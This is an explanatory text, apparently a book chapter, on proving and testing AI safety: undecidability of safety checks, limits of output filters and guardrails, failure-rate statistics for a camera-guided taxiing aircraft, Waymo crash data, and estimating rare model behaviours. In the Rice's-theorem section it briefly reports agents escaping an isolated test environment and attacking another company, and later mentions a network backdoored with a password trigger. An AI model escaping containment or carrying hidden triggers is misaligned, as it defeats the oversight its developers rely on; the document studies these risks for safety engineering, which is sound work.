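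It can be hard to tell whether even a short, readable program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. According to the paper, the conjecture is an open problem, with no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Running the program would prove it unsafe if it found an exception, but could never prove it safe, however long it ran.

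Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that accepts every program, always finishes and is always right. It doesn't rule out a procedure that gives up on some programs, or one that handles only a limited class of them. Nor does it prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, compare this with mathematics, where no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, yet mathematicians prove particular theorems all the time. (The symbols in the title are logicians' labels for claims about all cases and claims that some case exists.)

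### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem does not cover an ordinary feed-forward network, in which numbers pass once through a fixed stack of layers. Such a network always stops after the same number of steps, and its input has a fixed size. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an input of L bits allows only 2ᴸ possibilities, so a checker could in principle try them all. Nobody could check every possible taxiing image, but because their number is finite, the question is decidable, and methods such as branch and bound can often answer it with far less work. A taxi run of 3,000 images runs the network a fixed number of times, so that computation is finite too.

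The theorem can apply to recurrent networks if their memory and running time are unlimited. Such idealised networks can simulate any program, so an algorithm that answered every question about these networks would also answer every question about programs. This is why Bollig's undecidability result applies to recurrent networks that read inputs of any length. If engineers limit the number of steps, the questions become decidable.

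A language model normally stops after a fixed maximum amount of text. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, and Melo and colleagues warn that this loop may have no limit. If the agent also writes and runs programs, anyone who wants to approve those programs in advance faces the problem that Rice described. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the tests did not prove that escape was impossible. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build systems containing agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment.

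Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. He accepts that engineers may verify a fixed system, but they would need a new proof each time the system changes.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, often too many to check. Pérez-Acle also considers programs with a time limit of T steps. Any checker that is always right about them must spend roughly T steps on some short program, so in the worst case it can't be much faster than running the program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

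Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose true behaviour could be established, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. This is weak evidence about real agents, which don't write random instructions, but it shows that a worst-case theorem can't be used to predict how often a check will fail.

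### Perfect guards and complete rulebooks

Amer and colleagues study filters that inspect a language model's output before anyone uses it. They assume that the model can produce every finite text and that a policy classifies each text as forbidden or permitted. A perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action.

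Safe filters exist even for an undecidable policy, since a filter can block everything. But every safe filter for such a policy must refuse infinitely many permitted texts. If it wrongly refused only finitely many, someone could add those texts to a list of exceptions and get a perfect filter, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still err in only a tiny share of actual use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some safe filter refuses permitted texts less often than that rate. It passes a long but finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else. But making such a list requires sorting permitted texts from forbidden ones, and no single algorithm can always do that. If a filter sometimes passes forbidden texts, a low average error also gives little protection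 against an adversary who chooses the outputs. The theorem doesn't apply if outputs have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many of them and a perfect filter exists, though it may be very hard to find.

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and it needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time for every decision. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit, and the rules concern only their visible behaviour. Whether the rulebooks can be complete depends on the rule:

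| Rule | Can evidence identify every violator? | Can evidence identify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

For the last rule, a delayed answer looks the same as one that will never come, and answering one request doesn't show whether the program will answer the next. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook must leave out. The program performs the forbidden action only if the rulebook certifies the program as safe. A sound rulebook can't do that, so the program never performs the action and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

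A gatekeeper can still be useful. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, and it can reject other safe programs. For example, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which Pérez-Acle cites, admits extension programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a similar trade-off with different definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The theorem shows that no system can be all three, because a safe and trusted system fails on some tasks that people can easily and provably solve. One such task is enough to disqualify a system from general intelligence under this strict definition, so the theorem doesn't show that the system would do badly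 at its actual job.

### Arguments from complexity

Two other papers use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal theory that proves only true statements can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Suppose a program searches all the theory's proofs for one showing that some string's complexity exceeds a million bits, then prints that string. If the search procedure takes 10,000 bits to write down and the number one million takes about 20 more, the program is about 10,020 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program of a million bits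 or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore contains no such proof, although infinitely many strings are that complex.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this argument to guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering forbidden requests. The main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that infinitely many are forbidden, and that a checker accepts only statements that have a valid proof. Vassilev concludes that for every checker there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can't confirm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presented this in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

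That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker can't confirm that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than some number n, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing this. For example, a finite filter that refuses every prompt lets no forbidden request through. If the filter must also let permitted prompts through, the question becomes the one Amer and colleagues answer, and the answer depends on whether the policy is decidable. Vassilev also offers a version for prompts of limited length, but in one of its proof's two cases the unconfirmed statement is false, so a checker is right not to confirm it.

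NIST's practical advice is sound for a different reason: attackers keep finding ways past real guardrails. It recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Organisations would have to keep doing this after release, since no update is final.

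Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work. Here each string x records one input, the system's output and the policy it must follow. Hasan assumes that compliant records make up at least some fixed share of all strings of certain lengths, however long. Some compliant records must then be very complex, because there are too few short programs to output them all. The theorem states that for large enough n, a sound theory can't prove any statement of the form

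x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

Hasan's theorem concerns proving two claims together: that a record complies with the policy, and that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. Chaitin had already shown that the second is unprovable, but the first may be easy to prove. The theorem therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above that bound. Suppose the policy limits the taxiing aircraft's steering command to 60 degrees. Random noise in the camera image can make the record extremely complex, yet the verifier only has to read one number and compare it with 60. More generally, if an algorithm can decide whether a record complies, any reasonably strong theory can prove compliance for every compliant record. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, and the theorem does not rule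 this out.

### Designing systems for verification

Omohundro argues that the halting problem doesn't prevent engineers from verifying their own software, because they can design it to be verifiable and don't need to verify arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly replies to Alfonseca and colleagues that the programs people care about are not arbitrary. Melo and colleagues turn this into a method, which starts with a few components that provably have the desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. The method produces infinitely many systems guaranteed to have the property, but it leaves out many other safe systems.

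The reply works well for ordinary software. The developers of seL4 designed it to be verified, and the halting problem didn't prevent them from verifying it. The reply works only partly for a trained network, because people design the layout of the layers but training sets the weights. The layout can guarantee that the network always stops, or that its output stays within a fixed range, but whether the network finds the centreline depends on the weights. Designers can therefore ensure that an algorithm could answer a precise question about the network, but not that the answer will be the one they want or that computing it will be practical. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

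They also propose adding a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the final output meets the judge's criteria. A judge can easily enforce the steering limit. But to reject wrong estimates of the aircraft's position, it would need the true position, which is what the network is there to estimate.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces systems designed for verification. Their reply therefore depends on replacing the network with readable code, which nobody has yet managed for a network that processes natural images. As a compromise, engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they still have to check the resulting weights.

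### Judging a claim of safety or impossibility

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests asking students which product claims would require deciding a behavioural property of arbitrary programs, an exercise that would also suit buyers and regulators. One such claim is that a tool accepts any program, catches every unsafe one, passes every safe one and always finishes. No amount of engineering can make that claim true, so the seller should say which demand the tool relaxes. It might handle only certain programs, reject some safe ones, or sometimes give no answer. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of a model's output specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary.

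Someone who says that a particular system can't have a guarantee should explain how the system meets the assumptions of an impossibility theorem. The taxiing network doesn't meet those of Rice's theorem, so results about arbitrary programs don't affect a valid proof that its steering commands stay within the wheel's limits. The missing specification, not undecidability, prevents a proof that the network always finds the centreline.

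## Estimating the failure rate from tests

Without such a proof, engineers can still observe many taxi runs, count how often the aircraft goes beyond 10 metres, and work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### Counting failures

Suppose that each run has the same chance p of failure and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% standard rules out every value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

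(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million runs, the team needs about 3 million runs without a failure. After 4,000 runs without a failure, the team can conclude only that the rate is below 3/4,000, which is 750 times the limit. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4.7 million runs in total, because the chance of at most one failure in n runs at failure rate p is about e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. With two failures, the team needs about 6.3 million.

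The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 3 million runs, sees one failure and continues to 4.7 million, it gives a bad program two chances to pass. A program with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The test also rejects many programs that meet the requirement, so a developer needs a program far better than required to be likely to pass. A program with half the allowed failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

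At five minutes a run, 3 million runs take 250,000 hours, or more than 28 years for one aircraft that never stops. A hundred aircraft making ten runs a day each would need just over eight years.

### What the count assumes

The runs have to be independent. Ten aircraft following the same worn line on the same wet evening are likely to succeed or fail together, so the team learns little more from ten than from one. Images from the same run are even less independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical. A thousand runs produce 3 million images, and counting each as a separate test would make the evidence look 3,000 times stronger than it is.

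The tests also have to match real use. Three million runs in dry weather give no bound on the failure rate at an airport where it rains, and even a large number of runs can miss a condition altogether.

The limit of 3/n assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If the measuring equipment misses half of the runs that go beyond 10 metres, a test with no recorded failures supports a limit of 6/n. An aircraft's position on a taxiway is easy to measure, but checking a medical diagnosis may take months, and the experts may disagree.

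Finally, the program must stay the same throughout the tests. If engineers retrain the network after run 2,000,000, those runs are evidence about the old program rather than the retrained one.

### Rates too low to test

Aviation regulators often ask for much lower failure rates. Their best-known requirement is that catastrophic failures in civil transport aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this limit isn't absurdly strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

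Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion per 10-hour mission. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with this rate in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

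The taxiing requirement is easier. It allows one failure in a million five-minute runs, or about 12 in a million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. A limit of one failure in a million hours would be twelve times as strict.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not remove the need for long tests, though software engineers once hoped it would. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite records of some large systems in which about a third of the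 faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a rational observer should believe after a clean record. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability based on earlier knowledge (the prior) and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

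t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who claims a much higher chance must be relying on knowledge from before the test, and needs to be able to defend that knowledge.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would require 8.8 billion miles and take the same hundred cars 400 years.

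Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a car's safety by test-driving alone before selling it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that safety might not be accurately measurable until a great many of these cars are on the road, in which case regulators would have to allow them before seeing the evidence. A few million miles could be enough to measure the rates of crashes and injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

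### Waymo's record

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has nearly covered that distance. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, and it reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes its taxis had with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

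| Kind of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 |
| Airbag deployed in a head-on collision | 13 | 9 |

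To calculate the expected numbers, Waymo took police crash records and mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It excluded freeways, because its own freeway mileage is still small, and gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts. For injury crashes, it also allowed for the 32% that, according to a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

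Comparing rates in different units can have a larger effect. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed car for every 100 miles. Comparing crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed cars per mile for Waymo would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both.

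The data are now enough to settle whether these taxis have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same streets. Even for serious crashes, the evidence is good. The taxis had three, compared with 58 expected from the human baseline. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over this distance, so chance can't explain the difference. Even if the true average were nine, the baseline would have to be more than six times too high for human drivers to do as well.

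The head-on figures, 13 and 9, are too small to show a difference. Results for single cities can also be weak evidence. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its taxis had been in no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result, even though it amounts to a 100% reduction.

Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it counts deaths among serious crashes. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, a national rate that includes freeways, and a car that does not change.

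An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different baseline. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and started with crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, were 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, but other drivers ran into the back of them only 40% less often, which helps to explain the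 smaller improvement in front-to-rear collisions.

The results for individual cities varied much more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may account for the San Francisco result. The baseline may matter too, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas, including quieter streets that Waymo's taxis may seldom use.

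Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, notes that Waymo's taxis use only city roads mapped in advance and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study is independent but still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for most of Waymo's competitors. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurance trade association, wants reliable claims data on the causes and costs of crashes before insurers price driverless miles differently.

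The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo taxi is safer than a careful driver. None of the cities gets much snow, either. These objections limit where the result applies but don't undermine the comparison on the streets where Waymo drives.

### Getting more from fewer runs

A simulator can supply runs much faster than a real taxiway. A thousand computers working at real-time speed would complete 3 million five-minute runs in under 11 days. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests practical, but warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated surroundings are realistic and whether the program that judges the results is right. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs in one real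 run in 100,000 and always sends the aircraft off course. The real failure rate is then at least ten times the limit, however many simulated runs succeed.

Simulation is more convincing when it starts from real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its driving program in place of one of the drivers. The program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that the mileage can't yet provide, but it covers only crashes that people cause, not new kinds that the program might cause.

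Testers can also concentrate on the difficult cases. Suppose, as before, that one taxi run in a hundred takes place on a wet evening, and that other evidence rules out failures at any other time. The wet-evening failure rate can then be as high as one in 10,000, and 30,000 clean runs on wet evenings, a hundredth of the original number, are enough to show that it is no higher. This reduction depends on the other evidence. If runs at other times can fail too, and the team splits the allowed overall failure rate equally between the two groups, it needs 60,000 clean runs on wet evenings and about 6 million at other times.

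Importance sampling does this more generally. Testers run difficult conditions more often than they occur in reality, then weight each failure by the real frequency of its conditions divided by their frequency in the tests. If wet evenings make up 1% of real driving but half the test runs, a failure on a wet evening counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and any other failure counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a driverless car and estimated that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster (*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). The method requires accurate real-world frequencies. If wet evenings are three times as common as the testers believe, the true failure rate may be three times their estimate. Testers also need to know roughly which conditions cause failures, because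 failures in other conditions will seldom appear in the sample.

### Using earlier knowledge cautiously

Conservative Bayesian inference uses what engineers knew before the test without requiring more detail than they have. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply for a new network. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) showed how to start from a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million", and find the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with it.

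If θ is the engineers' confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and p is the limit they have to meet, their confidence in meeting it after n clean runs is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The pessimistic case assigns probability θ to a failure rate of exactly ε, and the remaining probability to a rate just above p, where a bad program is hardest to detect. For the taxiing aircraft, with θ = 90%, ε one in ten million and p one in a million, about 830,000 failure-free runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p. This is less than a third of the 3 million needed without the prior.

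The advantage disappears when engineers start with less confidence. If they are only 50% sure, they need about 3.3 million runs. If they are 90% sure only that the program meets the limit, with no reason to expect it to be better, testing never raises their guaranteed confidence above 90%. This is because, in the most pessimistic case, a program that meets the limit fails almost exactly as often as one that doesn't, so engineers can't tell them apart with any number of runs.

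The initial confidence therefore needs good evidence. This could come from a proof about part of the system or from the same team's earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. A claim of 90% needs eight earlier successes on truly similar projects. The team must also know that the earlier products met the strict target, which was hard to show in the first place.

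### Margins for single predictions

Conformal prediction instead gives a margin of error for the network's next estimate. Suppose the team runs the network on 999 images whose correct answers it knows, sorts the errors by size and finds that the 990th smallest is 0.8 metres. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the order. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of ranking among the lowest 990, so the team can attach a margin of 0.8 metres to the estimate with that level of confidence.

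This method works for any network and requires no knowledge of its weights. It requires only that the order of the images carries no information, which is a weaker condition than full independence. But the 99% is an average over all images. If one image in a hundred comes from a wet evening, the margin could be wrong on every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. Very small error rates also require very large samples. A margin that fails at most once in a million cases requires at least 999,999 earlier cases. For the aircraft, each case would have to be a whole taxi run, scored by its largest deviation from the line.

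That figure is lower than 3 million because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average across samples, so a team with an unlucky sample could have a margin that fails considerably more often.

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical version of local robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, run the network on all of them and return the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives this answer on a share q of all possible noisy copies, then no change to the original image smaller than

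R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a bell curve lies, so it is 2.33 for 99%. The method works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The network's internal design doesn't matter, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. Nobody can run every noisy copy, however, so the team estimates q from a sample and accepts a small chance that it is wrong.

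For the taxiing network, the output would be the median of the estimates, which stays within a given interval as long as more than half of them do. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and 99% of estimates in the interval, R is about 0.23. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One pixel value could therefore change by 0.23 if the others stayed the same, but if all 216,000 changed equally, each could change by only 0.0005, a small fraction of the change a passing cloud would cause. More noise would widen the guarantee but make the line harder to see. The aircraft would also have to run the network many times for each image.

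### Failures too rare to appear in any test

Near misses contain information that a count of failures leaves out. Suppose the aircraft strays more than 2 metres in one run in 10, more than 3 metres in one in 100, and more than 4 metres in one in 1,000. If each further metre is ten times rarer, the aircraft strays more than 10 metres only once in a billion runs, and a few thousand runs would be enough to suggest this estimate. But the pattern may not continue. If the network occasionally follows the line at the taxiway's edge instead, the aircraft will go past 10 metres, and small wobbles around the centreline don't help predict that.

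Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this kind of extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model might give safe answers throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model responds in the harmful way, even if it never does so in the trial. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests, and extend the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, so its forecasts don't account for new tricks that users discover after release.

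In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs that small language models produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They measured the true rates with about 4 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing. One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects the estimate for having favored them. The other recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a simple probability distribution to it, and calculated the probability that activity drawn from this distribution would produce the rare output.

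Both groups of methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find examples that lead towards the failure. If a saboteur has trained a network to misbehave when given a particular long password, no search is likely to find the password. Methods based on internal activity could in principle detect the danger without finding it, which is why Wu and Hilton want to improve them.

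Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that has been trying since 2022 to build a general theory of such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument resembles a proof but may assume that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. The two-unit network from the chapter on proofs, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), provides an example. If the inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1, h₁ is greater than 1 an eighth of the time, and so is h₂. If we treat the two as unrelated, the probability that both are greater than 1 is 1/64. But raising x₂ increases one and reduces the other, and accounting for this corrects the estimate to zero.

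The example also shows the main weakness of a heuristic estimate, which is that new information may raise or lower it, whereas a proof remains true. The estimate is a best guess, so a safety claim shouldn't present it as an upper limit.

Researchers have made progress, but only on small or artificial networks. In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random testing does with the same computation. Its researchers have since achieved this for wide networks with random, untrained weights, but training creates structure that is much harder to account for. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, and invited other researchers to explain one that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. That network has 432 weights, whereas the taxiing network has about 5,000 times as many.

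### What survives retraining

Each of these estimates applies to one fixed set of weights and may not hold after retraining. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair to ordinary software can increase its failure rate without limit, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time. Retraining a network to correct a failure carries the same risk.

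Frequent updates can leave each version with too few runs to support a strong claim. If the hundred aircraft make 1,000 runs a day and the team retrains the network every 30 days, each version completes 30,000 runs. Even if none of them fails, the team can conclude only that the version's failure rate is below one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers lack statistical tools for keeping the evaluation rigorous while retraining on new patients' data.

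Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by pointing out that studies of automatic braking also combine different products, and that splitting the miles by version would make each result less certain. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how the whole programme has affected road safety, but the combined record gives only indirect evidence about the latest version. For that version, Waymo relies on separate checks before release.

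Some evidence still holds after the network is retrained, including proofs about the steering formula, measurements of how often it rains, and the baseline for human drivers. A good record over many versions also supports some confidence in the team's methods, and that confidence can be the starting point for a conservative Bayesian calculation.

Recorded runs may be the most valuable part, because the team can feed their images to the new network and compare its steering commands with those of the old one. If the commands match closely throughout a run, the aircraft would have followed almost the same path, so a run without a failure counts for the new network too. Processing the 9 billion images from 3 million runs, about two petabytes of data, takes far less time than repeating the runs. If the commands differ, the team can't tell from the recording what would have happened next, because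 the aircraft would have moved differently and the camera would have seen something else. The team has to repeat those runs in a simulator or on a real taxiway.

The team must keep these recordings out of the training data, since a network can learn to do well on particular images without getting better at others. Reusing them to choose between versions is also risky. A network that fails on average once in a million runs has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test of 3 million runs, but if the team tries 20 such networks, each on a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team bases a claim on the version that passed, it should therefore report how many others it tested.

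## Finding the conditions in which a working program degrades

Even if the statistics are correct, a good test record shows only that a program works in the conditions tested, and the aircraft will also taxi in places and weather where it was never tested. Networks give little warning when conditions are unfamiliar. A network that has never received an image of a flooded taxiway still outputs an offset in metres, which may be wrong by any amount. Every aircraft in the fleet also carries the same weights, so a condition that makes one network fail can make them all fail at the same time.

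The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a program and those in which it is used.

### Infinitely many situations

Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards specialist at the French aerospace company Safran, gave the most sweeping version of the objection in June 2023, on a mailing list for safety engineers. *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (Chambers, 2023) reproduces the exchange. According to Ricque, engineers accept a dangerous system either because they have defined every state that could lead to a loss and shown that its probability is tolerable, or because a human in control can perceive what is happening and overrule the machine. He argued that a trained network can't meet the first condition, because the situations it may encounter are infinite or nearly so, and "training dataset size divided by infinite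 = 0".

This argument is too strong, because it would also rule out load tests on bridges and driving tests for people. The same fraction is zero for any finite set of observations. An aircraft's distance from the centreline, for example, can take infinitely many values, but tests at every ten centimetres also cover the gaps because the camera image hardly changes in between. The value of testing depends on how often new situations turn up and whether they resemble the tested ones in the respects that the network uses.

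The second question is much harder to answer for a network than for a bridge. A bridge engineer knows from physics that it matters how heavy the lorries are, but not what colour they are. Nobody has a list of which conditions matter for a network with two million weights, and if the network reads images, colour might matter a great deal.

Ricque also wrote that the best error rate he had seen in automotive work was about 3.3 in 1,000, and suggested discussing acceptability once networks got below 1 in 100,000 on test data. This fits poorly with his own argument, since a better score on the test data wouldn't make the fraction any larger. Chambers, who had spent ten years on computer control of chemical reactors, replied that engineers can't identify every dangerous situation but can identify the most probable ones and deal with them. That is sensible advice, though an improbable condition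 can still cause most of the failures.

### What daytime tests miss

Suppose the taxiing network fails once in a million runs by day, which is exactly the limit. On wet nights, when reflections of the lights stretch across the tarmac, it fails once in 100. Wet nights account for 0.1% of runs, and the team never tested on one. If all other runs are like daytime runs, the true failure rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

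This is about 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times the limit. One run in a thousand causes ten out of every eleven failures.

Daytime tests cannot reveal the problem, because even a hundred million runs would only measure the daytime failure rate more precisely. But 300 runs on wet nights would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so a team that knew to test in those conditions could find the problem in a few weeks of bad weather.

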